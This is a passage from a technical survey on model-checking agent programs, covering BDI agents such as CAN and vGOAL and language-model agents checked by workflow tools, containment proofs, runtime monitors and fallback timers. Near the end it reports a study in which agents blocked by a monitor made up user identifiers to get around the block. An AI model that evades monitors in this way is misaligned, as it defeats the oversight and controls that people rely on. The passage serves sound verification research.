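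The agent runs by applying replacement rules, each of which replaces one pattern in the diagram with another. Choosing a plan, for example, replaces the set of plans in an intention with the chosen plan and keeps the others as backups. Archibald and colleagues proved that a finite sequence of replacements reproduces each rule of CAN.

The program BigraphER applies every replacement that fits, so the search branches wherever the agent could pick another plan or work on another intention. To keep the search finite, Archibald and colleagues ban plans that call themselves. They also leave out the list of past actions, because it would make otherwise identical states look different. The states therefore do not record D(evacuate), so a programmer who wants to check whether the agent attempted `evacuate` has to make that action add a belief.

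The model checker PRISM then checks the resulting graph, in this case without probabilities. The formulas use A for "on every run", E for "on some run" and F for "eventually". CAN-verify always checks whether a task succeeds on every run, whether it succeeds on some run, and the same two questions for failure. Users can add checks that one or more beliefs eventually hold together. They write, for example, "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_venue holds", and the tool translates this into

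A [ F ("at_venue") ]

The user must match the wording of the tool's template exactly but doesn't need to know temporal logic. For the home with the sprinkler, the check that it evacuates on *some* run would pass, but the check that it evacuates on *every* run would fail. Only the second check corresponds to a required action.

None of these checks can express a trigger such as "whenever the agent believes there is a fire". A programmer can make the fire a task waiting at the start of the program, or supply several sets of initial beliefs for the tool to check one after another. Neither covers a fire that breaks out during another task. Archibald, Calder and colleagues address that gap in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments* by adding a model of the changing surroundings.

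### A survey aircraft and a patrol robot

Xu and colleagues tried the tool on a program for an uncrewed aircraft that surveys the area around a volcano after an eruption. The program has three plans and six actions. The agent has to collect and analyse dust and to take photographs, and it may alternate between these two tasks step by step. Both tasks need the aircraft's working memory and storage.

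The search for simple mistakes found nothing, but model checking showed that the mission does not always succeed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the tasks interfere with each other. The published program allows this run:

1. Memory and storage are both free, so the agent starts both tasks.
2. The dust task takes the memory.
3. The photo task takes the storage.
4. The dust task now needs storage to send its results, and the photo task needs memory to compress its pictures. Neither can continue.

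When Xu and colleagues made the agent finish the dust task before starting on the photographs, the mission succeeded on every run.

Their other example is a robot that cleans and inspects the floors of a building. The two-storey version has seven plans and six actions, and the robot keeps patrolling until it believes it has inspected both floors. The tool showed that the robot succeeds on every run, whichever floor it starts on.

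That result is limited because the upper floor starts clean and inspected, and success depends only on inspection. If the upper floor started inspected but dirty, a robot on the ground floor could clean and inspect the ground floor, reach its goal and stop. The check would still report success, even though the upper floor was dirty. A user-defined check that both floors are eventually clean would reveal the problem.

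Xu and colleagues do not report the number of states. As they increased the building to 20 floors, the time to construct the model grew exponentially, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. They consider this acceptable for a tool that developers use at design time.

One possible way to simplify such models is to detect when two of them behave identically. Burns, Sevegnani and colleagues (2026) take a step towards this in *Introducing The Maximum Common Bigraph Problem*, which presents an algorithm for finding the largest structure two bigraphs share. The algorithm applies to bigraphs in general, and its use for BDI agents is still only a possibility.

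### When the evacuation plan fails

A home may choose the right plan and then find that it does not work. In CAN, two evacuation plans could look like this:

```
leave : front_clear <- unlock_front; guide_to_front.
leave : back_clear  <- unlock_back; guide_to_back.
```

Suppose both exits seem clear and the agent picks the front, keeping the other plan as a backup. If it cannot unlock the front door because the lock has no power, it looks for a backup whose condition holds *now*. If the back exit is still clear, the agent tries it. Otherwise, the task fails and the agent drops it.

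A task succeeds if every step of any one of its plans works. In CAN, a wrong choice of plan is less serious when that plan fails, because the agent can still try the others. This recovery does not help the home with the sprinkler, because turning on the sprinkler succeeds and the agent does not try another plan.

In the original definition of CAN, an agent removes a completed intention and a failed one in the same way, so nobody could tell from the final state whether people got out. When Archibald and colleagues translated CAN, they split this rule into one for completion and one for failure, so CAN-verify can check for either outcome.

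Recovery can also run out of plans. Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, describe a rover that has to carry out experiments at two sites. For each site it has one plan for setting out from the base, one for setting out from the other site, and one for when it is already there. Even if every movement works, the mission can fail:

1. The rover drives from the base to site 1.
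2. Before doing the experiment, it switches to its other task and drives to site 2.
3. It returns to the first task, but cannot do that experiment at site 2. It drops the plan and uses a backup to drive back to site 1.
4. It switches tasks again. It cannot do the second experiment at site 1, and it has already used its plan for driving from there to site 2. No plan applies, so it may drop the task.

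CAN discards a plan once the agent has tried it, which is sensible if the plan was bad. Here the plans were fine, but the agent interrupted them at the wrong moment. Finishing one site before starting on the other avoids the problem, whereas alternating between intentions, as GWENDOLEN does, could cause it.

A CAN programmer can also wrap the task in a goal such as

```
goal(house_empty, leave, false)
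```

The agent then keeps pursuing `leave` until it believes the house is empty. The last entry is a condition for giving up, and `false` means the agent never gives up. It no longer abandons the evacuation after trying each door once, but if both doors are stuck, it will keep trying forever. A real home would need another plan for that case, such as calling the fire brigade.

### The chance that a task succeeds

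If every door can jam, no program evacuates successfully on every run, so good and bad programs both fail a yes-or-no check. *Probabilistic BDI Agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) therefore extends CAN so that an action can have several outcomes, each with its own probability.

Their main example is a robot that wraps two products and moves them to storage before they spoil. It can use a standard bag or a more expensive premium one. In the version in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis*, wrapping and moving each fail 30% of the time with a standard bag and 10% of the time with a premium bag. With premium bags for both products, four actions have to succeed:

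0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.6561

If one product gets a standard bag, the chance falls to

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.3969

PRISM returned both figures. With two standard bags, the same calculation gives 0.2401, but PRISM returned 0 because the robot may use a standard bag only while a product has enough time left, and no order of work leaves enough time for both products.

These numbers come from a Markov decision process, which separates chance (whether a bag breaks) from choice (what the robot does next). PRISM can therefore calculate the highest and lowest probabilities over all possible choices. The figures above are the highest. The lowest probability of saving both products is 0, because a robot that chooses badly lets one of them spoil.

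For a safety requirement, developers should rely on the lowest figure unless they know how the real agent chooses. The highest figure shows only that a good way of choosing exists, and PRISM can also output the choices that achieve that figure. In this case, the robot wraps the more urgent product, then the other, and moves them to storage only after wrapping both.

*Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2023) compared specific ways of choosing. Its figures can exceed 0.6561 because it used milder risks. Premium bags never fail, and a standard bag has only a 10% chance of failing when the robot moves the product.

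| How the robot chooses its next task | Both succeed | Only product 1 | Only product 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| In order of arrival | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One step of each in turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At random, favouring urgent tasks | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, but unwrapped products come first | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| The same, also counting the steps still needed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

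All six robots would fail a check that both products *always* succeed, although one saves both 97% of the time and three never do. How the robot chose bags mattered much less. When Archibald and colleagues let it pick bags at random, weighted by preference, instead of always taking the preferred one, the best result rose only from 97% to 98%.

Taking turns, as GWENDOLEN does, is among the worst methods here. The robot eventually gets to each product, but by then product 1 has spoiled.

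A probability is useful when failures are unavoidable and someone can estimate how often they happen. The example's designers supplied these numbers, and a real factory would have to measure them. The fault in the sprinkler program calls for a yes-or-no check instead. Nobody could say how often an unspecified agent would pick the wrong plan, and the programmer doesn't need an estimate, because rewriting the plan can prevent the error entirely.

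### Delivery robots in vGOAL

*Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) deals with vGOAL, an extension of the agent language GOAL. The rules in a vGOAL program derive an agent's possible actions from its beliefs and its current goal, the next one on its list. If several actions are possible, the model includes all of them, as with plans in CAN.

Yang and Holvoet's translator starts from the initial beliefs and goals and applies vGOAL's own decision procedure to find every possible next state. It repeats this until it has followed every run to its end. Because decisions depend only on the beliefs and the current goal, it can reuse earlier results when the same combination recurs. It then writes the model for NuSMV, which gives yes-or-no answers, or for Storm, which calculates probabilities. Yang and Holvoet prove that the model behaves like the program.

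The model stays finite because programmers must declare the possible values of every variable, such as the numbered locations in a warehouse, and give each agent a finite list of goals. The number of states still grows quickly. In the main case study, three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station and request permission to enter locations to avoid collisions. Every action can fail, and some failed movements disable a robot. Yang and Holvoet ran the checks on a laptop.

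| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the model | Time to check it in NuSMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 1 min 30 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min 21 s |

As with AJPF, building the model takes far longer than searching it.

The times are for checking two properties. The safety property is that the robots' battery levels and locations are acceptable on every run. The other is that at least one run without errors ends with all goals achieved. This is much weaker than saying the robots always deliver, which would be false because a robot can break down. Storm could calculate the probability that the robots finish, but the timed check establishes only that this probability is above zero.

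The formula for NuSMV is even weaker, because it would also hold if the robots could reach their goals only after making an error and recovering from it. Yang and Holvoet nevertheless treat the two versions as equivalent.

To find mistakes sooner, Yang and Holvoet split the largest case into 11 smaller ones. Three contain a single robot with its full list of deliveries, and eight contain all three robots with one delivery each, in every combination. Checking all 11 took about 25 minutes, compared with more than seven hours for the original case. Yang and Holvoet say that any error found this way means the program is unsound, but do not claim that a program without such errors is correct. For example, none of the smaller cases includes a robot starting its second delivery while another robot is still in its way.

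## Agents whose decisions come from a language model

A CAN or vGOAL agent may have several plans or actions to choose from, but its program defines them all, so a model checker can try each one. Many newer agents have no such program and instead describe the situation to a large language model, then carry out the tool call it returns, such as a database query or a command to unlock a door. The model has no belief base where a checker could look up the reasons for a decision, and it may respond differently to the same input.

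The software around the model is still ordinary code. It determines when to call the model, which tools are available and what happens after each call. It can also record every tool call, so a checker can still see whether the agent tried to evacuate a house. B(fire) needs a substitute, preferably an event that doesn't depend on the model, such as a report from a smoke detector:

□(fire_report ⇒ ◇evacuate)

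Like a belief, the model's own statement that there is a fire would be a poor trigger for the rule, because an agent that missed the fire would satisfy the rule even if it never evacuated.

### Checking a plan before the agent carries it out

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for language-model agents. They describe two ways to obtain a state graph that a model checker can search. Researchers can build the graph from the agent's plans or workflow, or write a state machine in advance and let the language model return any output within it.

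In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a language model translates a plan in plain English into a graph of states, and the requirement into temporal logic. A model checker then tests whether the graph satisfies the requirement. According to Dantas and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 96.3% at judging whether plans met their requirements, on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. But nobody verified that the generated graphs meant the same as the plans.

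A plan has a last step, so "eventually" has to mean before the plan ends. This makes a missing action easier to detect than in an endless run. For example, a plan to read the detector, call the fire brigade and log the incident violates the fire rule because it ends without an evacuation. If a plan does include an evacuation, the check covers only that plan, and the model may write a different one for the next fire.

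The translation can also go wrong. On one benchmark, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. A tool for translating requirements into temporal logic got 44.4% right by itself and 86.11% with a user's help. People can avoid this problem for the fire rule by writing the formula by hand, but they can't do that for plans the model produces while the agent is running.

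### Agentproof: checking a workflow

Developers often give a language-model agent a fixed workflow, a graph in which some steps call the model, some call a tool and some wait for a person's approval. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, check this graph before the agent runs. Their tool extracts it automatically from code written for four common agent frameworks. Users then write policies in a small language with seven forms, of which this one is closest to a required-action property:

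```
tool:fire_report -> F tool:evacuate
```

Agentproof turns the policy into an automaton with three states:

- *idle*: no fire report is waiting for an evacuation.
- *waiting*: a fire report has arrived, and no evacuation has followed yet.
- *violated*: another fire report has arrived before an evacuation.

It then searches pairs that consist of a workflow step and an automaton state.

1. It starts with the entry step and *idle*.
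2. It updates the automaton with the event that belongs to the current step.
3. It follows every edge out of that step, which gives new pairs.
4. If the automaton reaches *violated*, it reports the path that led there. Otherwise it continues until there are no new pairs.

The search is like the one for the robot and the obstacle, but it looks for a bad state instead of a bad loop. With 12 steps and three automaton states, there are at most 36 pairs of a step and an automaton state.

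Suppose a home's workflow lets the model choose between evacuating and just logging the incident. This is what happens if it chooses the log:

| Workflow step | Automaton state afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | idle |
| fire_report | waiting |
| assess (calls the model) | waiting |
| log_incident | waiting |
| exit | waiting |

Nobody has evacuated in this example, but the run passes because the automaton never reaches *violated*. The policy, as Xavier and colleagues define it, forbids only a second fire report before an evacuation. They deliberately limited their language to safety properties. However, they conclude in their proof that an evacuation follows every fire report in a passing run, which is false for the last report here.

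One reported result is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition. The search found a workflow that could draft an email without a human review afterwards. Under the definition, the tool should flag this workflow only if it can go on to draft another email. Either it can, or the program treats the end of a run differently from the paper.

For runs that end, adding one transition to the automaton, from *waiting* to *violated* when the workflow exits, fixes the fire policy. "Eventually" then means "before the run ends", and the search finds the violation on the path through `log_incident`.

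A workflow with a loop may never exit, for example if the model's output keeps sending the agent back to assess the situation. Agentproof checks that every step has a path to an exit, but not that the agent ever takes it. Its language can express a limit, such as "within ten steps", which would catch this loop. The home needs the extra move as well as the limit, because a run that exits after three steps never reaches the limit.

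Agentproof records an event for every tool a step declares. This is suitably cautious for forbidden tools, but it creates another difficulty for required actions. A step that offers both `evacuate` and `use_sprinkler` counts as an evacuation even if the model picks the sprinkler. To check the fire rule properly, a developer would have to give each tool its own step.

Agentproof can also raise false alarms, because it follows every edge in the graph, including edges the running program would never take. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens.

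To test the tool, they wrote 18 workflows of five to 12 steps and put faults in them. Five had structural faults, such as a path on which the agent drafted an email but never sent it. Ten had no step for human approval, though some may not have needed one. They also wrote 15 policies and compared the search with ten random runs of each workflow. The search found all the violations of forbidden-tool and "eventually" policies that appeared in those runs. It also found the missing email review, which had not shown up in the runs.

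The structural checks, such as looking for dead ends, reportedly took under a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. Dantas and colleagues list the 5,000-step figure as a result for the policy search, but that search never explored more than 24 pairs. The search would probably be fast on larger graphs too, but the experiments did not test this, and no one has reported how the tool performs on workflows that other people wrote.

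### When the model may return anything

A workflow restricts the model to a few edges. A stricter approach assumes nothing about the model except the type of its output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) represent the model in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so the proof must cover every action the procedure could return. They verify the surrounding framework, which decides what effect, if any, each action has on the outside world.

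Moon and Varshney's theorem concerns single steps. A policy relates the state before a step, the action the model returned, the effect the framework produced and the state afterwards. If the proof succeeds, every step satisfies the policy, regardless of the model's training or goals. They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, and believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework. The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the verified interface, and it does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware.

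The approach works well for prohibitions. A framework that rejects every call to unlock the front door keeps the door locked, even with a hostile model. But the fire rule fails, because a model that may return anything may return `wait` at every turn, and that run is a counterexample. Improving the prompt or the model would not help, because the check doesn't depend on either.

The rule that a fire report always leads to an evacuation can hold only if the framework forces the action. Suppose the framework counts the model's turns after a fire report and evacuates the house itself if the third turn passes without an evacuation. "On the third turn, the effect must be an evacuation" is a condition on a single step, so it has the form that Moon and Varshney's theorem covers. But the count stops if the model's server is down, because a turn passes only when the model answers, so the framework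 also needs a clock that runs independently of the model.

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also puts an unpredictable model inside a state machine. Its 23 templates include a liveness property, that every request to an external service eventually receives a response. Its experiments examined recorded runs of an agent based on GPT-4-turbo in 15 synthetic scenarios. The best version identified violations with 86.67% accuracy, compared with 80% for simple checks before and after each action, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the experiments tested how well the tool finds violations in recorded runs, they do not show that any property holds for every output the model could return.

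*Lean4Agent* (2026) makes the opposite assumption, that the model *can* produce a result that meets a step's postconditions if the step's preconditions hold. A developer could write a step whose precondition is a fire report and whose postcondition is an evacuation. The workflow would pass because *Lean4Agent* already assumes that the model can get from the report to the evacuation. This check can reveal that a step lacks information it needs. But, like CAN-verify's check that a task succeeds on some run, it does not show that evacuation always happens.

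One can estimate how the model behaves, which is a middle course between assuming everything about it and assuming nothing. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) observes an agent's inputs and outputs, builds a Markov decision process from them as the agent runs, and uses probabilistic model checking to calculate the chance of failure. This is difficult for fires because the agent will hardly ever have faced one. Even if it evacuated in all of 20 simulated fires, a failure rate of almost 14% would still be consistent with that record at the 95% confidence level. Updating the model would also make the old observations less relevant.

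### Why a monitor cannot supply a missing action

Most systems that enforce rules on language-model agents check each action just before the agent takes it. Such a monitor can block a forbidden action at that moment, but it has no definite point at which to enforce a required action such as evacuation, because the agent might still evacuate later. Stopping the agent would only prevent it from evacuating.

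Fred Schneider showed in his 2000 paper on enforceable security policies that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only safety properties.

Some evidence suggests that blocking agents' bad actions does not lead them to good ones. Dantas and colleagues discuss a study of simulated customer-service tasks in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They often made up user identifiers to get around the block, and some got stuck trying one after another. The study used only two fairly small open models and nobody has repeated it, so the exact numbers may not apply to stronger agents.

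A monitor can do more if it is allowed to change the agent's actions. Among the systems in the survey, only Agent-C replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one, while the others block, log or abort. In the Agent-C paper's tests, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. But a monitor can only replace a tool call that the agent makes, and an agent that ignores a fire may not make one.

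A fallback action removes this dependence on the model. Suppose a timer starts when the smoke detector reports a fire. If the agent has not called `evacuate` within 30 seconds, a small conventional program turns on the lights and sounds the alarm. The home then attempts an evacuation even if the model returns the wrong action or nothing at all, provided that the timer, lights and alarm work.

The model can then bring the evacuation forward but cannot prevent it. The home therefore also evacuates when someone burns the toast, even though the model might have been good at recognising such false alarms. If the designers let the model cancel the alarm, they lose the guarantee, because the model may return anything, including a cancellation during a real fire.

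### Pairing a language model with a BDI agent

Some researchers put language models inside BDI agents instead of replacing the agents with language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which is based on the AgentSpeak interpreter Jason and uses a language model to update the agent's beliefs and select its intentions. The survey also describes NatBDI, whose plans have conditions written in plain English. NatBDI uses a language-processing model to judge whether the agent's beliefs satisfy those conditions.

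According to the survey, ChatBDI's BDI structure makes its behaviour clear and explainable. Verifying that behaviour would still be hard because of the work given to the language model. If the model updates the beliefs, it may never add *fire*, and the fire rule would then not require any action. If it also selects the intentions, a checker would have to assume that the model's selection is fair.

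A generative model can also write plans for a BDI agent, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) cites work that takes this approach. This suits program model checking better, because a generated plan is as explicit as a handwritten one, and AJPF could check the program with the new plan in it. But someone would have to repeat the check after each addition, because in GWENDOLEN a new plan placed above the fire plan could prevent the evacuation. When a check takes minutes or hours, repeating it is practical during development but not during an emergency.

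Dantas and colleagues include no category for BDI programs in their classification. This is only weak evidence that nobody has verified a BDI program combined with a language model, because they excluded systems in which the language model was an incidental part of a conventional design.

Developers could instead keep the language model separate from the BDI agent, as Safe-ROS does with its navigation software and its small BDI safety agent. The language model would run the house, and a BDI agent with a verified fire plan would receive the smoke detector's reports directly and control the alarm. AJPF would then check only the BDI agent, and the result would not depend on the language model as long as the model could not change that agent's beliefs, plans or access to the alarm.
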